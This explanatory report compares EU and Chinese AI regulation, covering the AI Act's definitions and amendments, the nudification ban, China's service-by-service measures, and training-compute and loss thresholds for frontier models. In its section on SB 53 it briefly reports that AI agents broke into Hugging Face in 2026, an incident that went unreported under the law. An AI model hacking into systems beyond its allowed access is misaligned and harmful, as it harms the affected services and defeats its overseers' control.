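The EU and China both published draft rules for AI in 2021. The EU proposed a single law for all AI systems, with duties that depend on a system's purpose, while China has regulated one kind of service at a time, starting with the algorithms that recommend news and videos. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the EU was still negotiating its law and China was finishing its second set of rules.

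### Defining AI without naming a technique

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. It wrote in its *Explanatory Memorandum* that the definition of an AI system aimed to be "as technology neutral and future proof as possible", but the definition depended on a list of techniques. The proposed wording, reprinted with comments from three governments in *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), covered software developed with the "techniques and approaches listed in Annex I" that produces outputs such as predictions or decisions. The annex listed machine learning, systems based on logic and recorded expert knowledge, and statistical, search and optimisation methods. The Commission could update the list without a new law.

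The list covered enough techniques to look technology-neutral, but a system built with any other technique would have fallen outside the regulation until the Commission added that technique. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *EU Proposes New Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2021) observed that the Commission "clearly intends to cast a wide net", and the listed statistical methods could have included a spreadsheet that projects next year's sales from past ones.

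National governments and AI companies wanted a narrower definition centred on machine learning, so that fewer developers would be unsure whether the law covered them. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued that the broad definition violated technology neutrality, but its reasoning supported a more technology-specific law. It objected that the definition covered much more than the hard-to-interpret machine learning that caused new problems.

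The final Act has no annex of techniques. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system with some degree of autonomy that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" (amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). This definition closely follows one from the OECD. Sun and colleagues trace most regulatory definitions of AI to the OECD's work, and find that successive versions of the OECD definition made the boundary between a model and a system less clear.

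The word "infers" now largely replaces the annex in defining what counts as AI, but it is vague. In February 2025 the Commission published guidelines on which methods count, excluding basic data processing and very simple forecasts. Some of the detail about techniques has therefore returned as guidance, which is easier to revise than a statute.

### A law built on intended uses

The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and requires that people be told when they are talking to a chatbot. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. These include systems for listed uses, such as hiring, credit, education and policing, and AI safety components in products such as medical devices. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document the system, make human oversight possible and ensure that the system is suitably accurate.

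Whether a system is on the list depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider specifies in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. Software sold for ranking job applicants is high-risk whether it uses a neural network or hand-written rules. This approach works well for tools with one purpose and is neutral between techniques.

A language model has no single purpose. An employer can paste 200 job applications into a chatbot and ask for the best ten, even if the developer never sold it for hiring. If the law judged risk only by the developer's stated purpose, the duties for high-risk systems would fall on whoever adapted the chatbot for hiring, and that company could not inspect the training data or retrain the model. If the law judged risk by every foreseeable use, the chatbot would be high-risk for hiring, credit and policing at once, and its developer would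 have to test it for all of them.

Lawmakers knew about this problem before ChatGPT's launch. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021) proposed that supplying a general-purpose system should not by itself bring it under the Act. In December 2022, a week after the launch, the governments instead proposed applying some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems. ChatGPT's popularity then made the issue urgent. The Act had relied on the assumption that the maker of an AI system decides what it is for, much as Utah had relied on a forecast of how people would use digital signatures.

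### The chapter on general-purpose models

In December 2023 the EU's negotiators agreed to add a chapter on general-purpose AI models to the AI Act. Every provider must document its model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test their models, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP of compute.

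France, Germany and Italy had opposed such duties in the final weeks, arguing that the Act regulated "the application of AI and not the technology as such". DOT Europe, which represents internet companies, made a similar objection.

The new chapter's definition does mention a training technique. It covers models that show "significant generality" and can perform many distinct tasks, "including where" developers trained them using self-supervision at scale. In self-supervision, a model learns by predicting missing parts of its training data, such as hidden words. The word "including" makes self-supervision an example, so a general model trained another way would still qualify. The law on video cassettes has a similar safeguard in its reference to "similar" materials.

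Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that general-purpose models are poor targets for regulation, and that rules should instead address uses and impacts. One model can write a children's story, draft a contract and produce computer code, and each use raises different concerns. These uses have mostly technical features in common, such as the model's size, so rules for the model risk being broad but shallow. This criticism is stronger against the documentation duties than against the duty to test for dangerous abilities, because companies that build on a model often can't do that testing themselves.

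The chapter began to apply on 2 August 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's launch, and the Commission could not enforce it with fines until August 2026.

### Did departing from neutrality improve the Act?

*Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation*, a 2025 study in the *European Journal of Risk Regulation*, concludes that it did. The study examines nine policy documents from EU institutions, industry and civil society, including the final Act, that mention technology neutrality or future-proofing. It considers how neutrality affected three things that help a law last.

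The definition of AI is one of them. The author thinks its broad wording leaves room for future systems, but that the Act would have been badly outdated without the chapter on general-purpose models. That chapter, a technology-specific addition, widened the law.

The author is more critical of neutrality in the Act's risk-based approach. The duties for high-risk systems are so general that private standards bodies, often under strong industry influence, have to work out what the duties require. Providers need to consider only "reasonably foreseeable" risks, and the Commission can add new high-risk uses only within areas already on the list.

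The assessment of enforcement is more favorable, because the Act created a central AI Office and lets the Commission update some provisions, including the compute threshold, without a new law. But these updates happen without a full parliamentary debate, and Ohm objected to neutral surveillance laws for a similar reason.

Policy documents can support only part of the conclusion. Comparing the 2021 proposal with the final Act shows that the new chapter put duties on developers whom the proposal had barely touched. The claim that the Act will last longer as a result is a forecast, and the author accepts that its durability is so far only potential. The documents show how institutions and lobbyists used the word "neutral", but not whether companies obey the Act or behave differently because of it. The author also treats a wider scope as a sign of durability, although widening a law can make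 it over-inclusive.

It is also unclear whether neutrality caused the AI Act's original gap. The problem was the Act's reliance on intended purpose, which a different neutral trigger might have avoided. The EU's 2024 product liability directive is neutral too, but its test of defect does not depend on a single purpose chosen by the maker, and it needed no separate chapter for general-purpose models.

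### Postponed duties

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amending the Act, and the resulting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force on 27 July 2026. It delays the duties until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Its preamble lists late technical standards, late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities as the causes. This is a drawback of general wording, because a company cannot easily tell what "appropriate" accuracy means until somebody writes a standard, and the standards writers missed their deadlines. The duties had not yet applied to anyone, and technology had not made them outdated.

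The amendments also made parts of the Act more specific. They narrowed the term "safety component" to exclude AI used only for convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger people. They also added a list of codes for AI types and technologies, so that authorities can check whether an outside assessor is competent to examine a particular system. Like the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the codes help inspectors but do not determine what the law covers. The Commission can update them by a simpler procedure.

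### The ban on "nudification" apps

In late December 2025 Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, became able to edit pictures, and users made large numbers of sexualised images of women and girls. Regulators almost immediately opened investigations under existing EU laws on online platforms and data protection (Seck and Maier, 2026, *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*). But those laws covered such images only indirectly. Michael McNamara, one of the European Parliament's negotiators, spoke of a perceived "lacuna in the law" (Euronews, 2026).

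The Commission cannot extend the Act's list of banned practices by itself, so lawmakers added a ban to the amendments they were already considering. They reached a deal on 7 May 2026, according to Euronews (2026), and the ban has applied since 2 December.

It prohibits AI systems that generate or alter realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing the person in sexual activity, without that person's explicit consent. The ban also covers child sexual abuse material. Suppliers break it if they intend their system to produce such material, or if the system can foreseeably and repeatedly do so without significant technical modification and they have not put reasonable and adequate safeguards in place.

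The only technology the ban names is an "AI system", which is a broad term. Its other conditions concern the result, the person shown and whether that person consented, so the ban would cover a new method of generating images without amendment. The duty is also technology-neutral. The preamble suggests measures such as filters and training a model to refuse, but leaves the choice to the supplier.

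An app advertised as a way to undress anyone is plainly illegal. The rule on foreseeable results would still apply if its maker relabeled it a photo editor. That makes this ban harder to evade than the laser protocol, under which a weapon's status depends on what its designers intended. A general image editor such as Grok remains legal if its safeguards are good enough, which regulators will have to judge case by case.

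The ban does not cover someone who makes the same picture by hand with ordinary editing software, even though the victim suffers the same harm. It probably does not cover a pupil who uses an app on a photograph of a classmate either, because the Act's duties for users exclude purely personal activity. Prosecutors would have to rely on criminal law in both cases.

Openly shared models are harder to classify. An audit of Hugging Face by the research group AI Forensics, described in The Next Web, found that only 3% of the image tools it examined moderated their own output. The article argues that bans on apps leave the underlying models available. The EU's wording is broader than a ban on apps, since it covers any AI system, and the Act's exemption for open-source software does not apply to banned practices. A hosted tool where users upload pictures is clearly a system, but a bare file of model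 parameters might not be, and the outcome could depend on the uncertain boundary that Sun and colleagues describe.

Early compliance was poor. Nine of the ten leading nudification sites were still online on the afternoon of 2 December, according to research cited in NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites had received more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. The one that appeared to be offline was subject to Estonian law. One day is too short to judge compliance, but the result suggests that enforcement against sites based outside the EU will matter more than the definition.

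Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The European Commission announced in *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* that it had also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps off their services. Regulators can reach app stores and search engines more easily than an anonymous website. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines about the ban until 8 January 2027.

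### China's rules for each kind of service

China has no general AI law. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issues measures for particular services, usually with other ministries. The table compares the timing of these measures with that of the EU's two late additions. The products listed are well-known early examples and did not necessarily prompt the rules.

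| Subject | Date of rule | Early product | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: recommendation algorithms | In force 1 March 2022 | Toutiao, a personalised news app (2012) | More than 9 years |
| China: "deep synthesis", or AI-made media | In force 10 January 2023 | Zao, a face-swapping app (August 2019) | 3 years 4 months |
| China: generative AI services | In force 15 August 2023 | ChatGPT (November 2022) | 8½ months |
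| China: labels on AI-made content | In force 1 September 2025 | ChatGPT | 2 years 9 months |
| China: human-like companions | Draft of 27 December 2025 | Xiaoice, a Microsoft chatbot (2014) | More than 11 years, to the draft |
| EU: general-purpose models | Applied 2 August 2025 | ChatGPT | 2 years 8 months |
| EU: nudification ban | Applied 2 December 2026 | Grok's picture editing (December 2025) | 11 months |

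The recommendation rules let users switch off personalised suggestions and require delivery platforms to protect couriers' pay and rest. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must register their algorithms with the CAC. The deep synthesis rules cover forged and generated media and require providers to label content that might mislead people.

Regulators issued the deep synthesis rules on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The rules already covered software that writes text or holds a conversation, so they applied to chatbots from the start, but the duties they imposed were mainly about forgery. Three months after the rules took effect, the CAC proposed separate measures for generative AI. These added duties about the legality and quality of training data, and about illegal content in a chatbot's answers.

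The CAC's draft would have required generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. It also gave providers three months to retrain a model that had produced illegal content. The final version requires providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy, sets no retraining deadline and exempts organisations that do not offer their models to the public in China.

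The 2025 labelling measures require visible labels and hidden ones in a file's metadata. A national standard issued at the same time sets out the technical details. This follows the layered drafting that Koops recommended.

China's draft rules on AI companions cover services that imitate a human personality and form an emotional connection with users. Providers would have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and have a human take over when a user talks about suicide. Existing law already covered some harms from these services. Sun and colleagues describe how a Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. The court held the developers responsible rather than the maker of the underlying model because parts of the app outside the model had led it to produce the material.

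The measures overlap a great deal. The 2022 recommendation rules already covered algorithms that generate content. A company offering a chatbot to the Chinese public must therefore register its algorithm under those rules, follow the deep synthesis and generative AI measures, and label its output under the 2025 measures. If the chatbot acts as a friend, the companion rules would add more duties. Regulators reduced the duplication with cross-references, so the generative AI measures use the existing registration system, but the company still has to read several texts together.

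### Comparing the two approaches

The EU AI Act's definition of AI has covered every new kind of system so far, but the Act's main duties depended on a system's intended purpose and fitted language models badly. China's measures cover each service closely, but only after regulators have written them. General laws on cybersecurity and personal information fill some of the gaps. Both approaches are weaker before a model reaches the public. China exempts models that companies don't offer publicly, and the AI Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a system or model is on the market.

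There is little evidence yet about compliance in the EU, because the high-risk duties have not started. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, while Meta refused. In China, developers had registered 346 generative AI services by March 2025, but registration is weak evidence that they meet their other duties.

China's rules have had a clearer effect than the EU's. Baidu waited for regulators' approval before opening its chatbot Ernie Bot to the general public on 31 August 2023. But much of what regulators check is political, since the generative AI measures require content to uphold "core socialist values". Rules that control political speech effectively may do little to reduce other harms. In the EU, the new chapter has made developers publish more about their models, though some had published safety reports before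 it applied.

Both approaches have needed frequent additions or changes. The EU amended its general law less than two years after it entered into force, and has supplemented it with guidelines, a code and standards that are still unfinished. China brought four sets of measures into force in three and a half years and drafted a fifth. Adding new measures meant that China rarely had to rewrite old ones, but it also created more overlap between them.

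China can regulate AI quickly more because of its institutions than because of how it drafts its rules. The CAC and other ministries can issue measures without a legislative vote, while the EU needs the agreement of Parliament and national governments. The nudification ban took only 11 months partly because a bill to amend the AI Act was already under negotiation when the Grok scandal broke. If the EU copied China's service-by-service approach, it could not count on having a suitable bill under negotiation each time.

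## Training compute as the trigger for frontier AI law

The AI Act classifies most systems by their intended purpose, but lawmakers could not use that method to identify which general-purpose models might cause large-scale harm. The EU instead chose to identify them by training compute, which a developer can calculate before anyone uses the model. California and New York use the same measure with a higher threshold.

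### Why lawmakers chose compute

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to notify the government when they trained, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Two months later, EU negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Outside researchers estimated that GPT-4, then the leading model, had used about 2 × 10^25. By that estimate, GPT-4 exceeded the EU threshold, but the American one would cover only later models trained with more compute. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislatures continued to use its 10^26 threshold.

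The case for compute is based on scaling laws. As developers trained models with more computing power, the models' errors in predicting text fell along a smooth curve. Better prediction usually brought better performance at tasks such as coding, and a model that is good at finding flaws in software can help attackers as well as defenders. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argued on this basis that compute was the most suitable measure for identifying models that deserve a regulator's attention. They conceded that it is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk.

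Compute also has practical advantages. A developer can estimate it from the plan for the training run, before there is a model whose abilities a regulator could test. The company that rents out the chips can check the figure without learning how the model works. Because training costs rise with compute, a high threshold leaves out universities and small firms without a separate exemption. Heim and Koessler thought the threshold would be hard to avoid, since a developer that cut its compute would normally end up with a weaker and less dangerous model.

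### Working out the number

For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Predicting each token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. A model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of text therefore needs

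6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP

This is just over California's line and ten times the EU's.

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models N counts only the parameters in use. If the trillion-parameter model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, training it on the same text would take about 10^25 FLOP. Two models of the same total size can therefore fall on different sides of California's threshold.

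A regulator can check the estimate against the hardware. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip many developers used in the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, 10,000 A100s would take a year to reach 10^26 operations. Real training runs take longer because the chips are idle much of the time while data is moved to them.

The formula covers pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Heim and Koessler wanted the law to count only that stage. In the cases they knew of, later fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total compute, and at most about 14%. Developers also repeat it so often that measuring it each time would be impractical. But they also cite estimates that later work can improve a model as much as increasing its training compute 5 to 20 times would.

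Both the EU and California count computing used in the later stages of training. The AI Act's preamble includes fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data, and California's definition includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. Counting these stages has become more important because developers now use far more computing for reinforcement learning than they did in 2024. Neither total includes the computing a finished model uses to answer questions, even though models often do much better on hard problems when they have longer to reason.

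### A presumption in the EU, a definition in California

The AI Act classifies a model as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Using more than 10^25 FLOP to train a model only creates a presumption that it has them. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold or learning that it will. It may then argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.

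The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers evidence such as test results and the number of business users. Its power to change the threshold is meant partly to keep up with better algorithms and more efficient hardware.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies much more heavily on the compute threshold. According to the California Department of Technology, the law defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a broadly capable model that others can adapt) trained with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Officials cannot designate a model below the threshold, and showing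 that a model is harmless does not exempt a developer above it.

The National Law Review explains that every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The most demanding duties fall on large frontier developers, which must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their frontier models internally.

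An earlier version of the bill let California's Attorney General change by regulation which developers the bill covered. According to a bill analysis by the California State Assembly, amendments replaced this power with a yearly report in which the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models that exceeded the 10^26 threshold and cost more than $100 million in computing to train. It also covered some models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate the answers of a larger one. A distilled model can have much of the larger model's ability with far less compute, so a compute threshold alone could miss it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law, including the $500 million revenue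 test.

Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law too. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says all three state laws are built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, says the California law inspired the other two.

### Two errors in opposite directions

Developers keep spending more on computing, so more models pass a fixed compute threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will have passed 10^26. Most of them would be well behind the leading models of that year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, similarly concluded that regulators would have to handle a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.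 The law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) calls this "scope creep" and presents California's yearly review as protection against it.

A threshold that rises with the largest training run so far would avoid the problem. Kumar and Manning also considered rules of this kind, such as one covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in that run. Such a rule would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year. But a developer could not be sure in advance whether its model would be covered, because a rival's larger run might raise the threshold while the model was still in training.

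Meanwhile better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so dangerous models can slip under the line. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed models that had taken different tests on a single scale of capability, which let them compare models across several years. They estimated that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. After t years, a capability that once took 10^26 FLOP takes

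10^26 ÷ 6^t

or about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. By then it would be below even the EU's line.

Correcting for the two trends moves the threshold in opposite directions. Both columns of the table start at 10^26 operations. In one, the threshold falls by a factor of six each year so that it keeps covering the same capability. In the other, it rises fourfold a year, the rate at which Heim and Koessler found that training compute had been growing, so that it remains the same fraction of the compute used to train the largest models.

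| Years from the start | Line that tracks a fixed capability | Line that tracks the largest models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^27 |

After two years the lines differ by a factor of almost 600. Which is right depends on the law's purpose. If the worry is that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the line should fall, because that ability is no less dangerous when it takes less compute to produce. If the worry is that nobody understands the newest models, the line should rise as those models use more compute. Heim and Koessler add that the right level depends on how well society can defend itself. That might justify raising the line after, for example, software companies had fixed the flaws that a certain class of model could find.

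### The disclosure of December 2026

Laboratories usually keep their training compute secret, so until recently outsiders could not tell how many capable models had used less than 10^26 FLOP. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic partly filled this gap by disclosing that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, fell below that level. The disclosure appeared in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a post mainly about a different measure. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, added that public estimates had typically been too high and that better algorithms had contributed most to recent gains in capability.

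His colleague Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, discussed the consequences for regulation the same day. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report whose title means "Anthropic says most of this year's Claude models used under 10^26 FLOPs", summarises his remarks. McCandlish thinks a law with 10^26 as its only test may miss capable models, and that progress could speed up without larger training runs as AI does more of the research on algorithms. He wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of a training run.

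The disclosure covers only one company, which believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. The word "most" also allows for exceptions, and a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong discussion, points out that the largest Claude models may well have used more than 10^26 operations. According to the same discussion, the figure includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic seems to have counted roughly the same compute that California's definition covers.

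If outsiders also overestimated the compute in other companies' training runs, forecasts based on public estimates, such as Kumar and Manning's, may overstate how many models will exceed the threshold. The number of regulated models would then grow more slowly than forecast, and the more urgent problem would be models that should be regulated but fall below the threshold.

### What the disclosure means for SB 53

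Anthropic can't leave SB 53's scope just by releasing smaller models. A single model above the compute threshold makes its developer a frontier developer, even if the model is still in training, and Anthropic's revenue is far above the law's $500 million threshold. The duty to publish a safety framework, the protection of whistleblowers and the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk all apply to the company.

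Other duties apply to particular models. SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer releases a frontier model, so it would not require one for a Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, however capable the model was. Anthropic might publish the same information voluntarily, as it did before the law existed. The gap is greater for a rival that reaches similar capabilities without ever starting a training run above 10^26 FLOP, because SB 53 would place no duties on that company. Both models would be above the EU's compute threshold, and the Commission could also designate a model below it as posing systemic risk.

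SB 53's incident reporting went badly in its first serious test, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in summer 2026. The state said that the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). McCandlish attributes the gap to the law's reliance on a training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations. That is probably only part of the explanation, because most of the incidents SB 53 makes reportable involve death, injury or a catastrophe. Lowering the compute threshold would not bring a break-in that injured nobody into those categories.

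Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that California should have adopted his earlier and broader bill, SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024, arguing that a focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. The same criticism applies to the trigger in SB 53, which he signed a year later. SB 1047 defined reportable incidents more widely than SB 53, so it might have done better in this case. But it would have missed the same efficient models, because it also used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and added a $100 million cost test.

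### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic described a threshold of 10^26 operations as a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers' models. McCandlish argues that the change would probably affect Anthropic more than most companies, because its efficient training keeps more of its models between the two thresholds. This makes the proposal harder to dismiss as an attempt to burden competitors, although a company of Anthropic's size can afford compliance more easily than a smaller one.

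Lowering the compute threshold to a tenth of its current level would solve the problem only briefly. If training methods become six times more efficient each year, they become ten times more efficient in about 15 months, so a capability that took 10^26 FLOP in June 2026 would take 10^25 by about September 2027. Congress or a state legislature could easily take that long to pass the amendment.

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, has the opposite worry. In October, after a bill written by Anthropic began circulating in Congress, he warned that its threshold of 10^25 FLOP would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. On 30 November, he noted that leading models used about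 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). He argued that large laboratories could absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while small firms would struggle.

Four days later, Anthropic disclosed that some Claude models that advanced the frontier had used less than a tenth of his figure, which weakened the comparison with leading models. His point about small firms is stronger. Suppose a modern chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A run of 10^25 FLOP then takes about seven million chip-hours and costs around $14 million, before salaries and failed experiments. A well-funded start-up can already afford that, and the cost will fall as chips improve.

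A revenue test would address much of this objection. SB 53 already reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and a federal law could combine a low compute threshold with a similar test. Start-ups would then be exempt until their revenue grew. But the test would also exempt a company that raises billions from investors and trains a powerful model before it sells anything.

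Defenders of a high compute threshold see its narrowness as a merit. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* supports SB 53's limited scope, provided that California keeps updating its definition of the frontier as more firms become able to reach it. An efficient frontier model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is a problem for this view as well, because the law would miss a model of the kind it is meant to cover.

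### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler recommend using training compute as an initial filter, not as the only basis for deciding what a developer must do. A developer whose model exceeded the compute threshold would have to notify the regulator and test the model, and the test results would determine which precautions it needed. The developer could drop any precaution that proved unnecessary. Other measures, such as the results of capability tests, are better proxies for risk, but regulators can't obtain them early or cheaply enough to decide which models to examine.

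This defence answers many complaints about over-inclusion, because the developer of a harmless model above the line only has to notify the regulator and run some tests. It is a much weaker answer to complaints about under-inclusion, because a regulator that relies on the filter will never examine a dangerous model that falls below it. Since missing a dangerous model is the worse error, the threshold should be low and the duties it triggers should be light. Sacks's objection would lose most of its force if crossing a 10^25 line triggered only notification and basic testing, but not if it triggered the full set of duties.

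In 2024 Heim and Koessler expected better algorithms to weaken the link between compute and risk gradually, and they advised regulators to add other measures if that happened. A sixfold yearly gain is fast compared with the pace of legislation, and Anthropic's disclosure suggests that it is time to add those measures.

Compute may still separate leading developers from everyone else for some time. The commenter on LessWrong notes that if a new method makes training three times as efficient, a model that once took 3 × 10^26 FLOP still takes 10^26 FLOP. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which takes many experiments besides the final training run. A law that counted only the final run would miss most of that activity. The same discussion raises a concern about proposed international agreements to monitor large computing clusters, because a secret project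 would be easier to hide if it needed fewer chips.

### How compute does on the four tests

The EU's compute threshold has remained better than California's at covering the models it was meant to cover. It helps that the EU's threshold is lower, but the EU's power to designate models below it will matter more as methods improve. California's SB 53 began to miss intended models within a year of taking effect, sooner than any of the treaties and statutes compared earlier. Both thresholds are also likely to become over-inclusive if spending on training keeps growing.

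Although the trigger is a number, outsiders cannot easily judge compliance, because developers count their own compute and keep the result secret. Overestimates of Claude's compute show the difficulty. Regulators would need records from the developer or the company that supplied the chips. AI developers have an incentive to stay just below 10^26, as designers of treaty cruisers did with tonnage limits. Anthropic is unlikely to be doing this, since it has asked for a threshold that would cover more of its own models. Its efficiency has an ordinary commercial explanation, because a model that takes less compute costs less to train.

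The effect of these laws is hard to separate from what companies were already doing, since several leading developers had published safety frameworks before any law required them. According to the Carnegie report, SB 53 is meant to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy, and by that standard the unreported Hugging Face hack counts against it. The public learned of the hack anyway, but the state could not rely on the law to learn of future incidents like it.

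A compute threshold is easy to redraft, so keeping it current depends mostly on who has the power to change it. The European Commission can change its threshold by itself unless the European Parliament or national governments object. California's Department of Technology must deliver its first recommendations by 1 January 2027. It stopped accepting public comments for that review on 1 June 2026, six months before Anthropic's disclosure. By law, the department must prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. These criteria all favour keeping compute in some form.

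California may also make the compute threshold less important. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces recommendations that include baseline safety standards for all AI companies. The legislature would have to approve them, as it would any change to the threshold. At the sixfold rate, each year of debate cuts the compute needed to reach a given capability to one-sixth.

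## Triggers that name a capability, an activity or a company

A compute threshold misses more models each year as training methods improve, so developers and policy researchers have looked for other things to measure. A trigger could be based on how well a model predicts text, what it can do, what a company uses its chips for, or how much the company spends. Many of these ideas come from a 2026 debate about "pacing", or deliberately slowing the development of frontier AI. They are mostly meant to limit what developers do, but the same measurements could determine who a testing or disclosure law covers.

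### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unfamiliar text after pretraining and before any further training. For a test text of n tokens, it is

L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the actual first token, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. At a loss of 0.9, the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 41%, and at 0.7 about 50%. Researchers also use perplexity, which is e^L and carries the same information.

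On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. He proposed that developers promise not to cross "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He expects further transformative abilities to appear at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know which abilities, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026).

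A loss limit would fix the main fault of a compute threshold, because models that predict equally well have the same loss, however little compute their training took. The limit might need frequent revision, though. OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, measured on a sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. Models would have taken 11 months to cross Pachocki's window of 0.02 at the old rate, but would take seven weeks at the new one.

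Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's loss curve and three objections. The main objection is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to write code and solve scientific problems. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) ("Anthropic's research"), his figures compare the losses of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's index of general capability.

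| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

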